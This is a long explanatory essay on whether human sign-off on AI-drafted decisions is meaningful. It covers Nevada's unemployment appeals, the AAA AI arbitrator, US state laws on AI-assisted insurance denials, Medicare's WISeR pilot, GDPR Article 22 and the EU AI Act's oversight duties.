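The American Arbitration Association (AAA) also places responsibility on the signer, stating in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* that the human arbitrator is "ultimately responsible for detecting and correcting any deficiencies" and that "accountability" stays human. The $2,500 fee has to cover the AAA's costs and the arbitrator's pay. If she received $1,500 of it and normally charged $400 an hour, that would pay for less than four hours of her time. Mondaq's *The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator*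 raises the question of how arbitrators can check the model's output properly and still save the time the tool is meant to save.

Signers sometimes deserve blame. An arbitrator who had a week but signed without opening the evidence would deserve it, and so would a referee who noticed the missing letter but didn't want an investigation. Elish's idea applies when a signer is blamed for more than she could control, so it is a reason to give the signer more control or less blame.

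### Reasons, respect and mercy

The cleaner may want an explanation as well as money, and she can reasonably ask whoever denied her claim why the doctor's letter didn't count. A referee who weighed the letter can answer her, but one who only signed the draft would have to guess. Matthew Dahl, who studies legal AI at Yale, told Gizmodo that when a model drafts a ruling and a person edits it, officials or a court could have difficulty finding where an error began.

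A referee's signature can also make a bad ruling harder to correct. Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer at Nevada Legal Services, warned that a district court can't replace the referee's judgement with its own on questions of fact. That deference makes sense if the referee listened to the witnesses and decided whom to believe, but much less if she adopted the model's reading of a transcript.

In arbitration, the parties never see the AI's draft award or its analysis of the key issues, so they can't tell what the human arbitrator changed. Publishing the draft would reveal the changes but also give the losing side an easy complaint whenever the arbitrator departed from it, which might discourage her from making changes. The American Arbitration Association could instead publish how often arbitrators change the draft's outcome or the amount awarded.

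Another argument is that a person whose livelihood is at stake deserves the attention of someone who can understand what losing it means. In The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster*, the human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll accuses the state of deciding that a crisis "doesn't warrant a human being's full attention". This description of the plan is too harsh, because a referee still conducts the hearing and can ask the cleaner about her illness. But Nevada doesn't need claimants' consent to use the tool and gives them no way to opt out, and Driscoll says it is unclear whether the state will tell them about it. Telling them would take almost no effort, and keeping it from them seems disrespectful.

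Respect matters less when two construction companies are arguing over an invoice. Ordinary documents-only arbitration doesn't give them a hearing either, and they may care mostly about the cost.

People also value human judges because they can show mercy or make an exception. If the law excuses a late appeal for "good cause", a referee can decide that a mother had good cause because her child was in hospital. A model that drafts from earlier appeals may handle that case well, because hospital stays are common. It has less relevant material to draw on when nobody has offered the excuse before.

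This supports a human decider only where the law allows exceptions. A referee can't lawfully pay someone who doesn't qualify, however sorry she feels for him. Mercy can also be unfair, as when the judges in the war crimes experiment favoured the more sympathetic defendant. In a dispute between two companies, an arbitrator's mercy towards one comes at the other's expense.

### Public power and the skill to judge

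Nevada's referees get their authority from the state, so the public has an interest in who really makes their decisions. State senator Dina Neal objects that agencies adopted AI "without statutory action". If referees accept nearly every draft, whoever decides which old appeals go into the database will influence who gets benefits, even though no legislator voted on that choice.

This objection is serious, but a human signature doesn't answer it. Legislators could answer it better by deciding whether to authorize the system and on what terms, even if no person makes the rulings. The Nevada legislature will consider an oversight proposal in its 2027 session, after an earlier bill by Neal failed.

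An arbitrator's authority comes from the parties' agreement. *LaPaglia v. Valve* was the first court case about whether an arbitrator who used AI to help draft an award had outsourced the job. The AAA's rules reduce this problem by having both sides agree to the AI's role beforehand.

Using a model could also make people worse at judging. Stanfield said referees "won't have to research law as intensively" and called the AI something of a training tool. New referees could learn from good drafts, but writing a ruling teaches them things that reading one may not. For example, a referee who has to explain why she rejected a doctor's letter must first notice the letter. After several years, Nevada could have referees who have never written a difficult ruling from scratch and so are poorly prepared to correct the model's drafts.

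The department could prevent this by having referees write a random tenth of rulings without the model. This would keep most of the time savings. At three hours each by hand and 35 minutes each with the model, 100 rulings would take about 83 hours, compared with 58 if the model drafted them all and 300 if it drafted none. The department could also run the model on those cases afterwards to see how often it disagreed with referees who hadn't seen its draft.

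### Volokh, Huq and consent

The law professor Eugene Volokh thinks AI judges should be assessed by what they produce. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), he proposed that a panel compare opinions written by a program and by human judges without knowing which were which. If the program's opinions were at least as persuasive as those of an average judge, he would be willing to let it decide cases.

Nevada's 90 percent target lacks such a comparison. A model that satisfied referees 90 percent of the time would be impressive if two referees who heard the same appeal would agree only 85 percent of the time, but a poor substitute if they would agree 98 percent of the time. Amy Perez, who oversaw unemployment modernization in Colorado and at the US Department of Labor, told Gizmodo that states should use such tools only after establishing that they are at least as good as a human.

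Persuasiveness is the weak part of Volokh's test. A ruling that never mentions the cleaner's letter could read very well, and panel members would have to go through her whole file to notice the omission. Readers preferred a model's moral advice to a professional ethicist's, but that didn't prove the advice was right. A panel that checked each opinion against the evidence would be a much better test, though more expensive.

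Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he argues that human decisions can also be biased and hard to explain, and that a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision would often serve people better. In Nevada, this would mean testing the system properly and making the results available to claimants. Huq's argument is convincing for decisions with a checkable answer, such as whether someone earned enough to qualify for benefits, but less so for "good cause", because there may be no agreed answer to calibrate the machine against.

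The best defence of the AAA's system is that the parties consent to it. A builder who is owed $15,000 may never bring a claim if ordinary arbitration would cost him $10,000. He could reasonably prefer a somewhat less reliable decision for $2,500, especially if the other side accepts the same risk. But a company that benefits from delay has no reason to agree to a faster process, so consent may be hardest to get in the disputes where speed matters most.

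The AAA expects the tool to expand eventually into consumer and employment disputes, where people often agree to arbitration in standard terms they haven't read. Consent would mean much less there unless the customer or employee could still refuse after the dispute began. Unemployed Nevadans haven't agreed to anything and can't take their appeals elsewhere. Even a right to opt out would do little for someone who couldn't pay rent while waiting for a human-written ruling.

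### What people in the business say

Many of the people who know these systems best have something to gain or lose. Nevada's officials are defending a $2.6 million project, Google sells the technology, and the AAA earns fees from arbitration. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which calls the AAA's process "notably transparent" but notes doubts about its ability to judge credibility, makes money from disputes. The state workers' union says AI should never replace its members' judgement, a position that also protects their jobs. Driscoll advises employers on legal risk, and that advice is worth more when people worry about AI.

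Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that the expected savings would happen only "if the review is very cursory". That warning is fair for long hearings but goes too far for an average ruling, where even a half-hour review saves time. *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024), an article on a law journal's blog, warns that hasty approvals could add to the backlog if more people challenge wrong rulings.

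Perez and Michele Evermore, another former Labor Department official, seem to have less at stake. Perez thought the project could be worthwhile if claimants got paid faster and referees had the time and support to review cases thoroughly. Evermore worried about a referee who only has to tick a box while under pressure to clear a backlog. Their views are compatible because both depend on how much time the department gives its referees.

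### When a signature means something

Baum and colleagues draw on a theory of "meaningful human control" whose two conditions also help to explain what a signature should involve. The first, tracking, requires a system to behave differently when the relevant person's reasons are different. For a signed ruling, this means the outcome would have changed if the referee had found a good reason to change it. The second, tracing, requires someone who understands what the system can do and is in a position to bear moral responsibility for it. A referee who doesn't know that the model sometimes skips documents can't fill that role, because she won't know to look for the ones it skipped.

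Both systems meet some of the practical requirements:

| What the signer needs | Nevada's referee | The AAA's arbitrator |
|---|---|---|
| Her own knowledge of the case | Conducts the hearing | Has the parties' documents |
| A say before the model drafts the ruling | None in the published plan | Edits the key issues and comments on the analysis |
| Enough time | 10 to 30 minutes, by the department's later estimate | Up to five business days after the parties' comments are due |
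| Freedom to disagree | Can revise, but the department investigates | Can rewrite any part |

Nevada could improve its process by having the referee write down her decision, and whom she believed, right after the hearing and before she opens the draft. The model could then draft reasons for her decision and point out evidence against it. The department would lose little time, and the judgement would clearly be hers.

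Even then, she could sign only for what she heard and how she weighed it, because she could not check the database, the choice of model or the 90 percent target. A named official at the department should sign for those and have to explain to the cleaner why the state used a system that had missed documents in tests.

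## Laws that say which decisions a person must make

Several American states and the European Union legally require a person to be involved in some claims decisions. The laws differ mainly in what they require of that person.

Suppose the railway worker's surgeon asks her health insurer to approve the operation on her back. The insurer's software recommends a denial because she hasn't finished six weeks of physical therapy. Her surgeon's letter explains that she stopped because the therapy was making her leg go numb. A licensed surgeon who works for the insurer reads the software's one-line summary, doesn't open the letter, and clicks "deny" after ten seconds. Whether the denial is lawful depends on what legally counts as a human decision.

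### What American states ask of the reviewer

Most of the new state laws cover utilization review, in which an insurer checks whether care is medically necessary. Prior authorization is the most familiar form.

Oklahoma's House Bill 3675 would require the least. A qualified human professional would have to review an automated denial before it became final, according to LegiPlex (2026). But the bill wouldn't require reviewers to use independent judgement or stop them from relying on the AI's output, according to Mondaq. The House referred it to the Rules Committee in February (FastDemocracy, *HB 3675*, 2026), and National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) still listed it as pending in July.

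Iowa's governor signed a stronger law on 13 May, News From The States reported. Iowa General Assembly's *House File 2635* (2026) allows AI to do the initial review but not to be "the sole basis" for denying, delaying or downgrading a request on grounds of medical necessity. This common phrase leaves unclear what counts as another basis. If a reviewer's agreement counts, every signed denial complies. If only evidence and reasoning count, a reviewer who read only the software's summary has added no other basis.

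For requests made from January 2027, Iowa also restricts who can deny treatment. If a physician requested the treatment, only a physician in the same or a similar specialty can deny it, and that physician must sign a statement of the specific reasons. The requesting doctor can demand a conversation with a qualified reviewer within seven business days, and a different reviewer must handle any appeal.

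Georgia's legislators used a "sole basis" test in an earlier draft of Senate Bill 444, then replaced it. Under the Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444* (2026), software can't issue a denial until a person has conducted a review "in which a clinical peer participates", and it can't supersede the peer's judgement. A clinical peer is roughly a health professional in a comparable field. The law doesn't specify how much the peer must do to participate.

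Under Colorado's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026), a licensed professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues in the case must review and approve a denial, and someone must also review what the plan covers. Alabama's *SB63* instead requires the professional who decides to be able to evaluate the AI's recommendation in light of the patient's circumstances.

Utah's law regulates how the decision maker reaches a decision. Its sponsor wrote in Deseret News (2026) that denials should reflect "independent medical judgment, not automated screening". Utah Legislature's *Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments* (2026) requires the decision maker to exercise independent medical judgement and not to rely solely on recommendations from any other source. A decision maker who consults a specialist is exempt from the first requirement, but still can't rely solely on the specialist's recommendation.

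Washington's law is the most specific about the review. *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (Washington State Legislature, 2026) allows only a licensed physician or other health professional to deny a request on grounds of medical necessity. The reviewer must do so by "reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

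| State | What the law requires for a denial on medical grounds | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama | A professional who can evaluate the AI's recommendation decides | 1 October 2026 |
| Colorado | A competent licensed professional reviews and approves the denial | 1 January 2027 |
| Georgia | A clinical peer takes part in a review | 1 January 2027 |
| Iowa | AI is not the sole basis | 1 July 2026 |
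| Iowa, additional rule | A professional with relevant experience decides and signs the reasons | 1 January 2027 |
| Utah | A person uses independent medical judgement | 1 January 2027 |
| Washington | A licensed professional considers the patient's own case | 11 June 2026 |

Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* gives the dates for Alabama and for Iowa's first rule. Two stricter bills have not passed. A Louisiana bill would have required the signature of a physician who "personally reviewed the medical record and is responsible for the clinical judgment", but the state Senate withdrew it in May. Pennsylvania's House tabled a bill that would have required reviewers to document their assessment and judge independently of the AI.

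Colorado and Washington also prohibit AI from basing its determinations solely on group data. Under this rule, an insurer couldn't stop paying for every nursing-home stay on day 17 because the average stay is 17 days. But the rule would probably allow a program like nH Predict, which the plaintiffs in the Lokken case blame for ending nursing care too soon, because it combines the patient's own details with data on past patients, as every predictive model does.

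These laws also leave many patients out. States generally can't regulate health plans that employers fund themselves. Federal law governs Medicare Advantage, so the state laws wouldn't have protected Lokken. Washington's rule on denials covers only prior authorization, so it wouldn't apply to a system like Cigna's PxDx, which checks claims after treatment.

The federal government may challenge some state AI laws. Claims Journal's *As AI Laws Proliferate, Liability and Coverage Questions Multiply* (2026) reports that states adopted 280 AI-related bills this year and that the Justice Department set up a task force in January to contest laws it considers inconsistent with federal policy.

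### Free approval and restricted denial

Washington's law lets algorithms approve requests but requires human review before insurers use them to deny care on medical grounds. Colorado also allows AI to help with "expedited approvals". The other states restrict denials but don't put the same limits on approvals.

Some of the arguments for these laws don't justify requiring a person for denials but not for approvals. In Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026), Senator Tina Orwall, who sponsored Washington's law, said that only physicians should deny care because they have taken an oath to do no harm. But the doctors who allegedly signed Cigna's denials in batches had presumably taken one too. Colorado's legislators declared that AI can't comprehend trauma, grief, fear or hope. In EIN Presswire's *Polis Signs Bill to Strengthen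 AI Guardrails in Healthcare*, state senator Lisa Cutter called health care "a deeply personal, subjective matter". Such reasons for keeping AI from denying an operation would also apply to approving one.

A better reason is that the two mistakes usually harm different people. A wrongful denial can leave one sick person without treatment, while everyone who pays premiums shares the cost of a wrongful approval. Patients also need reasons only when they are refused, so that they can appeal. And automatic approval spares people the risk that a human reviewer will wrongly turn them down.

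Suppose software can approve 800 of every 1,000 requests, and 24 of those are for treatment the patient doesn't need. If each treatment costs $2,000, the insurer wastes $48,000. Doctors could review all 800 requests for $20,000, at $25 each. If they caught half of the unnecessary treatments, the insurer would avoid $24,000 of that waste. But if they also wrongly refused 5 percent of the other 776 requests, about 39 patients would lose care they needed. Automatic approval is clearly better for the patients. The insurer might still prefer the reviews, because it would save about another $78,000 by not treating those 39 people.

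The case for automatic approval is weaker for expensive or risky treatments. If each treatment cost $20,000, the reviews would save $240,000 by catching the same 12 mistakes. An unexamined approval can also harm the patient, for example if an unnecessary back operation injures her. An insurer could have doctors review requests for major surgery while letting software approve scans and physical therapy.

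Automatic approval can also hide discrimination. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients all need the treatment they request. The software approves 800 requests from the first group and 600 from the second, and sends the rest to doctors, who wrongly refuse 5 percent of the requests they review from each group. The doctors refuse 10 patients in the first group and 20 in the second, so patients in the second group are twice as likely to be denied treatment, even though a human made every denial. An audit of the denials alone might miss this, because the disparity came from which requests the software approved. Washington and Colorado prohibit discriminatory use of AI and require periodic reviews of its performance, which could reveal the disparity if the insurer also compares approvals.

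If a law requires a doctor's review only for denials, an insurer could avoid that review by approving part of a request. When a patient's doctor asks for 20 days in a nursing home and the software approves 10, the insurer could call that an approval. Washington bars insurers from using AI as the sole means to "deny, delay, or modify" care, and lets patients appeal when an insurer authorizes less intensive care than the doctor requested. Iowa similarly bans downgrades made by AI alone.

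### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Washington is also one of six states in a federal experiment that gives the reviewing companies a different incentive. The others are Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma and Texas. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model began in January 2026 and is due to run for six years. It brings AI-assisted prior authorization to traditional Medicare, which had seldom required approval before treatment.

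WISeR covers selected services that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud, including skin substitutes, implants that stimulate nerves, and a type of knee surgery for arthritis. A provider can either ask for approval before treatment or treat the patient first and have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays. Private technology companies screen the requests with AI and other tools, but a licensed clinician must make any decision against payment. The rules therefore divide the work much as the state laws do.

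Medicare pays each company a share of the spending that its reviews prevent, adjusted for its performance on quality measures. If the share were 10 percent, refusing an $8,000 procedure would earn the company $800 before adjustments, and approving it would earn nothing. A company can do well honestly if it finds a lot of waste, but it would earn the same $800 for refusing a patient who needed the procedure, unless someone got the refusal reversed.

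The quality adjustments are supposed to counteract this, and they could if a wrongful denial cost the company more than it earned. But somebody has to find the wrongful denials, and reversals on appeal will miss most of them if patients challenge as few decisions as they do in Medicare Advantage. Medicare could have independent doctors re-examine a random sample of denials, including unchallenged ones, and charge the company for its mistakes. Paying a fixed fee for each review would be safer still, although the companies would then have less reason to look for waste.

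### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

In European law, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a general right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right isn't limited to health care, denials or AI, so it would cover a scheme like Robodebt, which only averaged people's incomes.

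An organization can automate the decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the outcome and ask for a human to intervene. Automated decisions that use health data are allowed only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and both require safeguards.

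The word "solely" raises the same problem as Iowa's "sole basis". European data protection regulators say an organization can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this approach to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said staff had been involved, but the court found their role little more than symbolic.

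Later that year, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered decisions that involve two organizations. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan and sells the score to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and argued that it merely supplied information, while the lenders made the decisions.

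The Court of Justice held that the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The Court of Justice was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the woman would have to ask the lender for an explanation. But the lender wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA wouldn't have to tell her.

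The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells an insurer fraud scores or estimates of how much care a patient needs. The score might still count as the decision even though a doctor or adjuster signs the refusal, if she refuses almost everyone with a low score.

It is less clear what rate of agreement with a score would show that people rely on it too heavily. Even a careful reviewer will nearly always agree with an accurate score, so a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that she defers to it. Her decisions on test files with known answers would be better evidence.

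In a 2025 ruling on the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. Giving them a complicated formula isn't enough. Unlike most of the American laws, this lets claimants ask how the software reached its recommendation as well as why the reviewer accepted it.

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but in February 2026 it replaced its version of Article 22. Organizations can now automate significant decisions more freely, although they must tell the people affected and let them ask for human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. The new rules define a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, which should make it harder to avoid them by having someone sign off without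 really reviewing the decision.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening the EU's Article 22 too. Its draft would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. This would matter a great deal to insurers, since a claimant can now argue that automation wasn't necessary because the insurer has staff who could have read her file.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

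The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to their risk. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the organization that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

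Neither Article 14 of the EU AI Act nor Article 22 of the GDPR generally requires a person to make each decision. An agency could let a system decide benefit claims automatically and still satisfy Article 14, if staff monitored the system and could detect problems and intervene. Article 22 might require more human involvement in an individual case.

The list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to decide whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, including health care, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. It also includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, and systems that help apply the law to facts in court or in certain kinds of out-of-court dispute resolution. But it doesn't include private insurers' decisions on claims. Software that recommends refusing the railway worker's operation therefore generally wouldn't be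 high-risk unless it was used on behalf of a public authority, even though software that sets her health insurance premium would be.

The Act's definition of AI isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so Robodebt would probably fall outside the Act even though reclaiming benefits is on the list. Amsterdam's Smart Check, which learned from past investigations, would very likely count as high-risk.

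These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### The ten-second denial

Most of the American laws are too new for courts to have settled what they mean, and several aren't in force yet. Judging by their wording, the railway worker's denial would fare roughly like this:

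| Law or bill | Would the denial be lawful? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma's bill | Probably | A qualified person reviewed it |
| Georgia | Probably | A clinical peer took part and nothing overruled her |
| Alabama | Probably | The law stresses the reviewer's competence |
| Iowa | Unclear | Her agreement may or may not count as another basis |
| Colorado | Doubtful | Reading one line may not count as a review |
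| Utah | No | She relied solely on the software's recommendation |
| Washington | No | She didn't consider the surgeon's letter |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only under an exception | Her involvement was a formality |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Probably not covered | A private insurer's claims decision isn't on the list |

Iowa's additional rule for 2027 might not change the answer. The doctor would have to sign specific reasons, but software could write them, and "she did not complete six weeks of therapy" is specific and true. But if the surgeon phoned the doctor to discuss the denial, the doctor would quickly learn about the numb leg.

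Washington's rule is the easiest to enforce because it lists what the reviewer must consider. The railway worker's lawyer could ask whether the doctor opened the letter. In Utah, the doctor could insist that she had exercised independent judgement, even in a very quick review, and this would be hard to disprove in court. Colorado requires insurers' AI systems to keep audit logs. If those logs included reviewers' activity, they could show that she opened one page for ten seconds. If a state combined Washington's list with such logs, an inspector could check compliance without guessing what the doctor was thinking.

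Washington's law can make a reviewer look at the evidence, but she might still follow a bad recommendation, as participants in several of the oversight experiments did.

Car and home insurance claims mostly fall outside these new laws, but an older rule may help. The law firm McGuireWoods notes that most states have adopted a version of a model act under which an insurer may not refuse to pay "without conducting a reasonable investigation based upon all available information". The rule covers the investigation, whether or not the insurer used software, so it avoids arguments about what counts as AI or as the sole basis for a decision. A ten-second investigation may be reasonable if the policy expired before the storm, but not if the adjuster must decide whether hail or old age destroyed the roof.

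Another weakness of the health laws is that most of their restrictions apply only to denials based on medical necessity. An insurer could instead let software reject the railway worker's request because of "incomplete information", and no doctor would have to look at it. Colorado limits this by covering denials based "in whole or in part" on medical necessity. Utah requires insurers to report how many requests they deny because of incomplete information, so its regulator could at least notice if that number jumped after January 2027.
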